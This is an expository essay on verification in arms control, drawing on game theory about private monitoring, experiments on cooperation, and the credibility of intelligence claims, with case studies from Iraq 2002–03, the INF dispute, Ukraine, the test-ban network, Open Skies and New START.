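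Strategies that depend on only a limited number of recent rounds are safer. If each government reacts to the last three reports and rarely misreads one, it can be almost certain that the other is reacting to the same three. Mailath and Morris showed that cooperation based on such a strategy under public monitoring survives if monitoring becomes private to a small enough degree. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* reports that a related proof in their paper was flawed and supplies a replacement. The result suggests that treaties should make a response to an alarm lapse after a fixed time, in case the parties later disagree about what set it off.

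A more general theorem further weakens the second premise. Sugaya (2012), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that a folk theorem holds in almost all games with private monitoring, provided that each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't need communication, a public coin toss, or anything close to common knowledge of what has happened. Sugaya notes that such near-common knowledge may not exist when monitoring is neither almost perfect nor almost public. The theorem shows that suitable strategies exist for patient players, but it gives no reason to expect governments to find them.

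### What people do when the signals are private

Aoyagi and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory at New York University. They paired 206 participants at random and anonymously to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After every round the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending, which gives the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.9. When a game ended, participants got new partners and started another, and they kept playing this way for at least an hour.

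Each participant played under one of three conditions. Under perfect monitoring, players saw what their partner had done. In the other two conditions, they saw a signal of their partner's choice that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Under public monitoring, each player also saw the signal their partner had received. Under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about their partner. Expected payoffs were the same throughout. The figures below are from the 2015 version of the paper, and the cooperation rates cover the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

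| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

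A lenient strategy does not automatically punish a single bad signal, and a forgiving one can return to cooperation after punishing. Leniency makes sense when signals are noisy. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that, with this experiment's payoffs and error rate, strict grim trigger under public monitoring would have yielded only about 37 per cent of the gains from full cooperation.

Under private monitoring, the most common strategy was to defect in every round, with an estimated share of 27 per cent. The second most common was to keep a running score between −2 and 2, adding 1 for a good signal and subtracting 1 for a bad one, and to cooperate unless the score was negative. The third was a version of grim trigger that defects permanently after three bad signals in a row.

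So participants did not ignore private signals of defection, though a player certain that the partner was cooperating would have. They had good reason to take the signals seriously, because many of the people they might meet really were defecting. Aoyagi and colleagues note that a population of people with different fixed strategies can have the same effect as one opponent who chooses at random. The doubt that Sekiguchi had to build into the strategies may arise on its own when players are unsure what kind of rival they face, as governments usually are.

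The results do not rule out an advantage for public signals. Cooperation in the first round was significantly higher under public than under private monitoring. Over all rounds, the gap between 58 and 46 per cent was not statistically significant, but with only four sessions per condition the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Pairs also made matching choices slightly less often under private monitoring (66 per cent of the time) than under public monitoring (71 per cent).

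The private condition was also easier for participants than secret intelligence is for governments. All participants heard the same instructions, so they knew what sort of signal their partner was getting. After each game, they saw the full record of both players' choices and signals, so they could learn how often alarms had been false. Rival governments rarely have either advantage. The experiment also involved only pairs. Aoyagi and colleagues describe earlier work by Duffy and Ochs, in which participants changed partners within a group every round and saw only what happened in their own pair. Cooperation broke down even in groups small enough that it was possible in theory.

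In an experiment reported in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found that talking before the game produced very high cooperation at first. With perfect monitoring, this was enough to maintain cooperation, but with imperfect monitoring, where signals are noisy, players had to keep talking.

In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) varied how much public signals revealed about players' choices. In one condition, the signals about the two players always matched if both had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that one had cheated. In the other, the signals were independent. In theory, cooperation required a discount factor of at least 0.54 in the first condition and 0.81 in the second. The experiment set it at 0.8, just below the second threshold. More than half of the participants in the first condition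 used mismatches to detect cheating, but cooperation was no higher than in the second. Players who could be sure that their partner had cheated tended to punish and not forgive, while those who could not be sure were more lenient. More conclusive evidence of cheating may therefore increase punishment without increasing cooperation.

### A weaker second premise

Secret information still does not create common knowledge, so the second premise is true as worded. But the parity argument works only if this means rivals cannot base cooperation on secret information, and neither the theorems nor the experiments support that. The defensible claim is that secret information makes cooperation harder. Two states with a shared verdict can follow a simple rule and begin and end a punishment together, while states with secret reports have to tolerate some apparent cheating, follow more complicated strategies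 or keep telling each other what they have seen.

This helps explain how the US–Soviet limits of 1972 could work without joint inspectors, because the channel for raising questions about compliance made the arrangement more like the models in which players communicate. In those models, the rules of the game give each player a reason to report honestly. Governments cannot count on such rules, so they have to judge whether to believe a rival's accusation.

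## Credibility: why an interested party's evidence persuades less

A government could partly solve the problem of secret intelligence by telling others what it has found. Suppose state A announces that state B has 110 launchers, ten more than the cap allows. Every government hears this and knows that the others have heard it, but only the fact that A made the claim becomes common knowledge. Each listener still has to judge whether the claim is true, and A may gain from being believed.

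Intelligence therefore has two separate defects as a basis for joint action. Other states do not have it, and when its owner shares it, they have reason to doubt it. Publishing the intelligence fixes only the first defect. Other states have reason to doubt it even if they do not think A is lying, because A might be mistaken or might have shown only the evidence that supports its position.

### Why a claim that costs nothing teaches little

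Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that some settlement would usually leave both sides better off than a war. Part of his answer is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not. Sharing this information could prevent a war, but states also have what Fearon calls incentives to misrepresent it. They may exaggerate their strength to gain concessions, or hide it to keep an advantage in battle.

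In Fearon's model, A decides how much to take from B, and B then either fights or gives way. Before A moves, B can announce what it would fight for, and it loses nothing by doing so. If a threat to fight led A to take less, B would make the threat whether or not it meant it. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. Fearon's historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

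Fearon discussed what states say about themselves, but the same reasoning applies to accusations against other states. If a third state, C, imposes sanctions on B whenever A accuses B of cheating, and A benefits from the sanctions, A has a motive to accuse B whether or not B has cheated.

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that require nothing of the speaker and that the listener cannot check. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a speaker can reveal everything to a listener with the same interests, but can convey nothing useful to one whose interests are directly opposed. For the cases in between, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that more information gets through when the two sides' preferences are closer.

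For example, suppose A knows how many launchers B has above the cap, and C thinks every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. C wants to buy one missile interceptor for each extra launcher, but A wants C to buy ten more. If C believed exact figures, A would overstate the number by ten. But A can credibly say whether the number is below or above 30. C then buys 15 interceptors or 65, the average of each range. If the true number is exactly 30, A wants C to buy 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30, A prefers that C buy 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

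A could credibly distinguish as many as seven ranges if it wanted only one extra interceptor, but it could convey nothing if it wanted 25 or more. The same briefing can therefore inform a close ally but be nearly worthless to a state with different aims.

Fearon allows two exceptions. A state can make its words more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, or by building a reputation over repeated dealings. But a costly signal shows that A is determined, not that A is right. The American troops gathering near Iraq in early 2003 were good evidence of American resolve but no evidence of what Iraq had in its bunkers.

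### How far an accusation should change a neutral state's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. Suppose C starts out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that B is cheating. A neutral inspection team is as accurate as the joint team in the previous section, with an 80 per cent chance of reporting a real violation and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the team reports a violation, C's belief should rise to

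(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275, or about 0.87.

Now suppose that C hears only from A, which would accuse B in 90 per cent of cases if B were cheating and in 60 per cent if it were not. After an accusation, C's belief should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 0.39.

| What C hears | C's belief that B is cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
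| The neutral team reports a violation | 0.87 |
| A accuses B | 0.39 |
| The neutral team reports no violation | 0.08 |
| A could have accused B but does not | 0.10 |

A reports real violations more often than the team does, but its accusations persuade C much less. The strength of a report as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when B is cheating than when B is not. The team's report is 16 times as likely when B is cheating, while A's accusation is only 1.5 times as likely. A's false accusations weaken the evidence equally whether they come from lies, honest mistakes or wishful thinking, so C doesn't need to know which.

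Because A is so ready to accuse B, C learns much more from A's silence than from its accusations. If A says nothing, C can be almost as confident in B as if inspectors had cleared it.

Additional accusers strengthen the case only slowly. It would take seven states like A, each with independent evidence, to persuade C as much as one report from the neutral team. If all seven were repeating a single defector's story, the other six would add little to the first accusation.

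### Iraq, 2002–03

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to prove that it had disarmed, and inspectors returned after four years away. UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear weapons.

On 5 February 2003, at the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003), the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his own government's evidence. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described what defectors had said. He told the Council that these were facts, not assertions, but admitted that he could not reveal everything and that he found the photographs hard to interpret himself.

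Britain's foreign secretary called the case powerful and authoritative. The Chinese and Russian ministers asked for the evidence to go to the inspectors, who could test it on the ground. These reactions broadly followed each government's existing position, as the cheap-talk model would predict, although Britain also had its own intelligence. Aldouri (2003), Iraq's ambassador, complained in a letter two weeks later that he had been allowed seven minutes to answer a 90-minute presentation.

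The inspectors disagreed with Powell on several points. Powell had shown photographs of a munitions depot at Taji and said that guards and a decontamination truck marked four bunkers as chemical weapons stores. The truck was gone in a later image, and he took this as a sign that Iraq had cleaned up before an inspection. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, replied that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movements could just as easily have been routine. After more than 400 inspections, his teams had found no banned chemical or biological weapons apart from a few empty chemical munitions, and they had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

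The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows that inspectors could answer questions a distant observer could not. Powell said that most American experts believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. He asked why Iraq would keep tightening the specifications for something as disposable as a rocket. The IAEA asked Iraq and examined its design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, which ElBaradei presented to the Council on 7 March, reported that Iraq had copied the original measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987, and that successive committees had changed them while trying to make the copies work. The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges.

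ElBaradei also reported on documents that appeared to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq. Powell had left Niger out of his presentation, but the American and British governments had both publicly alleged that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The IAEA compared the form, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were not authentic.

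The secret CIA memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after ElBaradei's report and released in 2019, did not dispute his conclusion. It noted that the United States had expressed concern about the documents' truthfulness when it gave them to the IAEA in February. The inspectors had exposed the forgery within weeks of receiving the documents, using a comparison that other experts could repeat.

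Blix said that Iraq had failed to account for many banned items, including perhaps 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, but he warned against concluding either that the agent still existed or that it did not. He also confirmed one of Powell's charges, that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres. According to the United Nations summary of the March meeting, he expected the remaining verification to take months. His inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, the day before the war began, as he later recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

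After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Powell had also cited four human sources for his claim that Iraq had mobile factories making biological weapons, and the number of sources made the claim look much stronger than it was. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the main source, an engineer code-named Curveball, had invented his account, and that American military intelligence had labelled another source a fabricator months before the speech.

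### Russia's banned missile, 2014–18

Governments that doubted the American evidence on Iraq avoided an error. Doubt does more harm when the accusation is right, as it probably was in the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. This 1987 agreement banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, so the United States could not send inspectors when it later suspected Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The State Department made the accusation public in its compliance report of July 2014. NATO took more than four years to endorse the accusation, even though the missile threatened the alliance's European members most.

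| Date | What the United States had made public | What NATO declared |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2014 | Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which the report did not name | Russia should ensure full and verifiable compliance |
| November–December 2017 | The missile's Russian designation, 9M729 | The allies had identified a missile that raised serious concerns |
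| July 2018 | Few further details | Without a credible answer from Russia, a violation was the most plausible assessment |
| 30 November–4 December 2018 | An account of how Russia had tested the missile and concealed its purpose | The missile violated the treaty |

The last disclosure helped explain why the violation had been hard to see. The treaty let Russia test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at long range from a fixed launcher. According to the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, Russia tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher. Each kind of test could look legal on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range.

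The allies' statements became firmer as the United States disclosed more, but disclosure may not have been the cause. American officials also briefed allies in secret throughout the period, and the Dutch government said in November 2018 that it could confirm the violation from its own intelligence. Some European governments also had a political reason to hesitate, because a formal finding might hasten the end of a treaty that protected them. That reason weakened in October 2018, when President Trump announced that he intended to withdraw anyway.

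Russia continued to deny the charge. In January 2019 it displayed the missile and said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, but observers could not confirm that range by looking at the missile. The treaty ended that August without a joint finding on the missile's range.

Byman's *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (2025) draws on more than 35 conversations with current and former officials and experts, which suggest that allies' doubts about American intelligence are common. Some allies worried that Washington shared only what supported its preferred policies. South Korea has few satellite images or intercepts of its own, so it finds American conclusions about North Korea hard to challenge. Some Australian analysts feared losing their independent judgement, recalling that their country went to war in Iraq based on incorrect American intelligence. Most of the people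 Byman interviewed still valued American intelligence highly, so their doubts make it less persuasive but do not lead them to ignore it.

### The warnings about Ukraine, 2021–22

In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States published far more intelligence than governments usually do. In early December 2021, officials released an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 3 February 2022, the State Department said Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack to use as a pretext. When a reporter asked for evidence, the department's spokesman pointed to the statement he had just made.

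Two weeks later the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the Security Council how he expected the attack to unfold. He acknowledged that some people doubted him because earlier American intelligence had been wrong, and said he had come to prevent a war, not start one. Russia denied that it planned to invade, but it invaded on 24 February.

Some allies had doubted the warning too. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm and that Moscow had other options. France could see the same troops as everybody else but read Russia's intentions differently, so a shared count of Russian battalions would not have settled the disagreement. Distrust of the United States therefore does not fully explain France's doubts.

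The disclosures were useful even though they did not convince everyone. Pfaff and Ripley (2024) report in *Unveiling Public Safety* that the disclosures helped allies prepare evacuation routes and alternative supply chains, and let officials rebut Russian falsehoods in advance. Such precautions make sense even when a state's belief in the threat is fairly low. In the earlier example, a state that put the chance of a violation at 0.39 might well plan an evacuation but would probably want more certainty before imposing sanctions that hurt its own economy.

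### How published intelligence can earn belief

Defenders of intelligence can reply that a published claim need not stay cheap talk. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Commercial satellites have made some intelligence claims more verifiable. When the United States said that Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, newspapers could buy photographs of the camps from private companies, so readers did not have to rely on Washington's word.

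This works best for large objects in the open. A photograph can show trucks outside a bunker, but not what is inside it or what orders the drivers have. Pfaff and Ripley recommend releasing the main judgements without the raw reports behind them, which protects sources but leaves outsiders with less to check. In models of verifiable disclosure, the listener can treat missing evidence as a bad sign, because a speaker with good evidence would show it. But an intelligence agency may hold back good evidence to protect a source, so C cannot tell whether evidence is missing because the case is weak or because the agency is keeping it secret.

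Later events are another check, and a record of accuracy can make an accuser more believable, as Fearon's exception for reputation suggests. But the effect depends on what the record consists of. Suppose C thinks A is equally likely to be a careful accuser or an eager one. A careful accuser has the neutral team's rates, making an accusation in 80 per cent of cases with a violation and 5 per cent of cases without one. For an eager accuser, the rates are 90 and 60 per cent. An accusation then raises C's belief in a violation from 0.3 to 0.53.

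- If A makes one accusation that proves false, the chance that A is careful falls from 0.5 to 0.08. A's next accusation raises C's belief only to 0.41.
- If A makes one accusation that proves true, the chance that A is careful hardly changes. It falls slightly, to 0.47, because an eager accuser also catches real violations.
- If A stays silent in three cases in which the suspected state later proves innocent, the chance that A is careful rises to 0.93. A's next accusation then raises C's belief to 0.80.

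A false alarm therefore does great damage to a government's credibility, and a correct accusation does little to repair it. Restraint does much more, but outsiders rarely hear about the accusations a government decided not to make. Correct accusations help more when they include detailed predictions. An eager accuser can easily be right that a rival is planning something, but is much less likely to be right about the timing and direction of an invasion. The warnings about Ukraine probably did more for American credibility than the simple example suggests.

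### When the inspectors are accused of bias

Verification bodies are not automatically credible either. Powell told the Council that Iraq's vice-president had accused the inspectors of spying. The charge had some history, since UN inspectors in the 1990s had worked closely with Western intelligence agencies. If C thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the inspection team behaves like the eager accuser A, the team's report of a violation raises C's belief in the violation to 0.69 instead of 0.87. That is still much higher than A's own accusation would raise it, but greater suspicion would remove most of the advantage.

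Inspectors keep their credibility because others can examine how they reached their findings. Blix told the Council that inspectors, unlike governments, must rely only on evidence that they can examine themselves and present publicly. He used intelligence tips to decide where to look, and one led to a private home containing documents on uranium enrichment, but he did not repeat the tips as findings.

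The case of the Al Samoud 2 missile shows that independent findings can persuade even the accused state. UNMOVIC invited missile experts from several countries to study data Iraq had supplied, and they agreed unanimously that the missile exceeded the range limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles under UN supervision on 1 March 2003. The threat of invasion was surely a major reason, as several Council members pointed out, but Iraq was under the same threat when it rejected Powell's other charges.

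## Equal access to data in arms-control treaties

The inspectors in Iraq had a Security Council mandate that Iraq could hardly refuse, but most verification depends on consent. States therefore have to agree beforehand on who will receive the evidence, and their agreements differ widely. Members of the nuclear test-ban treaty can all receive the raw measurements. Members of the Open Skies Treaty could buy copies of one another's aerial photographs. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data that nobody else received. The IAEA gives its members conclusions but keeps most of the underlying data confidential. These differences matter for the third premise of the parity argument, that agreed verification can supply common knowledge.

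### How test-ban data reach a government

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996 (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2022). It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and some still have not. In the meantime, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network, which is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. By late 2021, the CTBTO had certified 303 of these 337 facilities, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

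The data reach governments in five steps.

1. A station records vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea or air, or radioactive particles and gases. The host state owns and operates the station, but the equipment adds a digital signature so that recipients can detect tampering.
2. The station sends its data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.
3. Computers there pick out possible signals, match those from several stations to a single event, and estimate its time, place, depth and strength.
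4. Analysts correct the computers' list and issue a bulletin of events.
5. Member states receive the bulletin and can also obtain the recordings behind it. A state with its own specialists can repeat the analysis and look for mistakes.

The treaty text published by the CTBTO requires the organisation to make available "all data, both raw and processed", and to give every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". Any party can also ask for the techniques that the organisation's data centre uses in its analysis.

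The bulletin describes events and does not accuse anyone of breaking the treaty. Ringdal and colleagues point out that member states must judge possible violations for themselves, whereas the IAEA's secretariat does much of this work for its members. Norway relies on NORSAR, a seismological institute that gives the government more detailed assessments than the Vienna staff have a mandate to provide. Many countries have no such institute. The CTBTO offers them training, free software and help identifying the source of an event, and NORSAR has trained specialists in Central Asia, partly at Norway's expense. This help narrows the gap, but a country with two trained analysts still has to take more on trust than Norway does.

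The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the CTBTO reported the results to the signatories in special sessions. In January 2016 North Korea claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb. Experts in several countries doubted the claim because the seismic signal was about as strong as the one from its 2013 test. Any signatory could examine the same recordings. The network may miss very small explosions, however. India announced two on 13 May 1998, and seismologists could not find either in their records.

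The Security Council passed a unanimous sanctions resolution after every North Korean nuclear test. The shared data probably helped by settling what had happened. But North Korea announced the tests itself, and the United States, Russia and China have their own seismometers, so the Council might well have acted without the network.

Ringdal and colleagues also credit the treaty with an international norm against testing, noting that states had carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996. Data sharing cannot explain all of this restraint, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty existed. A later section discusses a dispute over a possible test at China's Lop Nor site in 2020.

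Because host states run the stations, they can switch them off. After an explosion at a Russian missile-testing range in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity temporarily stopped sending data. A Russian official said that supplying the data was voluntary, since the treaty was not in force. Equal access let every signatory see which stations had stopped and when, though it did not prevent the gap.

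### Practising together before there was a treaty

Experts from East and West had argued about detecting underground tests since the 1950s. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that after an American test in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the signal only up to 400 kilometres away. Scientists protested, and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres.

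At a conference in Geneva the next year, experts considered a network of up to 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The rest might need inspections. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, while American experts estimated 100. Each estimate suited the experts' own government, because Moscow wanted few inspections and Washington wanted many.

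In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could cooperate to detect seismic events. Its early members included the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan, and China was taking part by 1986. The group designed a system for exchanging data and ran three large tests of it.

| Test | What participants exchanged | Where they analysed it |
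|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, sent mainly over a network built for weather reports | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, sent over faster links | The same four cities |
| 1995–2000 | Data sent as they came in, eventually from more than 200 stations of several kinds | One prototype centre in Arlington, with visiting scientists from many countries |

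More than 50 countries took part in the third test. The prototype centre published bulletins covering 99,212 events, and its software later went to Vienna. By the time diplomats began negotiating the treaty in 1994, their technical advisers had spent years analysing the same recordings with agreed methods. Ringdal and colleagues say the negotiators drew heavily on this work.

Joint practice gave many countries access to data, some experience of analysing it, and reason to trust a procedure they had helped to design. Nobody can say whether the negotiations would have failed without this practice, since the end of the Cold War had also made a treaty much easier to reach. The experts practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so governments could share their recordings without revealing anything about their weapons, an advantage that is rare in arms control.

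### Should secret intelligence be able to start an inspection?

Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a state that suspects a test can request an inspection of the site. The negotiators disagreed about what evidence the state could use. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the talks by the British disarmament group Acronym, describes the dispute in detail.

The United States and Russia wanted to let states use national technical means as well as data from the shared network. They argued that a cheating state could calculate what the network would miss and design an explosion to evade it, but could not be sure what a rival's satellites would detect. China and Pakistan objected that only a few states had such means, and that accepting them might legitimize espionage. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that allowing information from these means to trigger inspections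 would put most members in "an extremely unequal position". Pakistan's foreign minister warned that such information could be selective and unreliable, a concern similar to the one about interested accusers in the previous section.

Negotiators put forward several compromises. France suggested accepting evidence from both the network and national means but giving them different weight. South Africa proposed that the treaty organisation evaluate national intelligence itself. Under Australia's draft, an inspection requested using network data would go ahead unless two thirds of the treaty's executive council voted against it, while one requested on national means alone would need two thirds to vote in favour. Iran's draft allowed requests based only on network data. China and Pakistan also wanted the network to have its own satellites, which would have given everyone the same pictures, but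 most states did not want to pay for them.

The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker". According to Acronym, the administration feared that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would not certify the treaty as verifiable if they could not use their own information. The final text therefore allows a state to base a request on network data, national technical means or both, provided that it obtained the information in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", which Russia understood to exclude spying.

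China accepted the wording and turned to the voting rule. The draft required a simple majority of the 51-member council, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection. China said it could not sign unless the number went up, and the United States eventually agreed to 30. The four extra votes make it harder for one state and its allies to send inspectors into a rival's territory based on their own intelligence.

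After an inspection approved by the council, the inspected state would have 48 hours to comment on a draft report. The organisation would then send the final report to all parties with those comments attached. This follows the division of labour between intelligence and inspection described in the first section. The treaty is not in force, so no state can use this procedure yet and nobody can show that it would work. American agencies got the access they wanted, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

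### The French proposal for a satellite agency

France had proposed shared satellites before China and Pakistan did. In May 1978 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the UN General Assembly. The agency would monitor compliance with arms-control agreements and help to monitor crises, so that states without satellites would no longer depend on what the United States or the Soviet Union chose to show them.

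A UN group of experts studied the proposal and recommended building the agency in stages. The agency would begin with a centre for interpreting other countries' satellite photographs, then add ground stations to receive data directly from those satellites, and finally launch its own. Starting with interpretation would have addressed unequal ability to analyse data as well as unequal access to it.

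Both superpowers opposed the plan. The Soviet Union argued that verification should be left to the parties to each agreement, not to a standing agency that watched everyone. The United States questioned the cost and doubted that so many governments could agree on what to photograph and what the pictures meant. These were reasonable concerns, but the two governments also had an obvious interest in keeping an advantage that only they shared. Without their support, the agency was never created. Western European states later set up a smaller satellite centre in Spain, which now belongs to the European Union and serves its member states.

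### Open Skies: the same photographs for both sides

Aircraft offered a cheaper way to share pictures. In 1955, President Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other take aerial photographs, but the Soviets dismissed the idea as spying. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 revived the idea for North America, Europe and the former Soviet Union. Flights under the treaty officially began in 2002, and the treaty eventually had 34 members.

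A state that wanted to fly over another gave at least 72 hours' notice. After arriving, it presented a flight plan, and the host could not declare any region off limits merely because it contained secrets. The host could insist on supplying the aircraft, and officers from both countries were on board. Several states could share a flight. In December 2018, an American aircraft flew over Ukraine with observers from Canada, France, Germany, Romania, Britain and Ukraine.

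The Open Skies Treaty limited what the sensors could see. Ordinary cameras could show detail down to 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. The limit was 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Members could use only types of equipment that every member could buy, and they could send experts to examine an aircraft before it entered service. These rules kept richer states from gaining an advantage by bringing better cameras, and they reassured the country being overflown about what the flights could reveal.

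Under the Open Skies Treaty, the observing and observed states each received the images from a flight, and any other member could buy a copy. The observed state could not easily claim that an image was fake, because its own officers had been on the aircraft. But the treaty did not provide for joint analysis of the images, so members could still disagree about whether a column of tanks was there for an exercise or an attack.

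Members carried out about 1,500 flights before the treaty began to break down. The United States complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border, and had refused a flight over a major exercise in 2019. It also accused Russia of photographing American infrastructure to identify targets. Russia denied breaking the treaty and made complaints of its own. The United States left in November 2020.

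Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass its images to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left the treaty in December 2021. The treaty already restricted the use of the images, but Russia did not trust America's allies to respect that rule. Equal access is less valuable to a state that expects some members to share the data with a rival outside the treaty.

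The sharing gave smaller countries images they could not have taken themselves, and it brought air forces that might one day fight each other into regular contact. It is much harder to show that the flights changed what any government did. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when both it and Ukraine were members. By the time Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, private companies were selling satellite images about as detailed as those the treaty allowed, so the treaty's end was probably a smaller loss than it would have been twenty years earlier.

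### New START: data for two

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counted under the treaty's own rules. The two governments still collected most of the information they needed with national technical means, as Woolf explains, but they also gave each other data that satellites could not provide. *New START and Verification* (2011), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supported the treaty, outlines how the verification measures worked together.

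- In regular data exchanges, each side declared where its missiles and bombers were and how many warheads they carried.
- Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so that the other side could follow it from one base to another.
- Notifications kept the data up to date. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, for example.
- Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight covered weapons that were not deployed.

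The parties track each weapon from the time it enters the accounts until they agree that it has been converted or destroyed, which Mayhew and colleagues call the lifecycle principle. This makes a false entry hard to maintain. If Russia moved a missile without reporting it, inspectors might find the wrong number at one base, or a satellite might photograph a missile where the records showed none.

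The inspections tested the declarations and did not try to count everything. Suppose Russia put extra warheads on a share f of its missiles and lied about them, and that each inspection checked one missile chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false entry in n inspections would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If Russia cheated on 10 per cent of its missiles, ten inspections would have a probability of about 0.65 of catching it, and twenty would have a probability of about 0.88. If it cheated on 20 per cent, ten inspections would have a probability of 0.89. The physicist Ivan Oelrich used this reasoning to defend the treaty. The reasoning applies only to missiles at declared bases, so the two sides still needed their satellites to look for hidden ones.

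New START gave equal access to data only to the United States and Russia. Everyone else received little more than totals, such as the 1,549 deployed warheads that Russia reported for September 2022. Britain and France had no right to inspect Russian bases, and China had no right to detailed data from either side. A NATO ally that wanted to know more had to rely on what the United States chose to share, which raises the problem of credibility again.

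The New START verification system stopped working long before the treaty expired. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States later responded by withholding most of its data. By then the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

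The legal framework was therefore the main thing that ended on 5 February 2026. It consisted of the caps, the right to demand that data exchanges and inspections resume, the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and the joint commission for discussing problems. That April, Mayhew and colleagues wrote that nothing had replaced this framework.

The years after 2023 give some idea of how useful the shared data had been. The US State Department reported to Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. It said Russia was probably close to the limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. American satellites were still working, but they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

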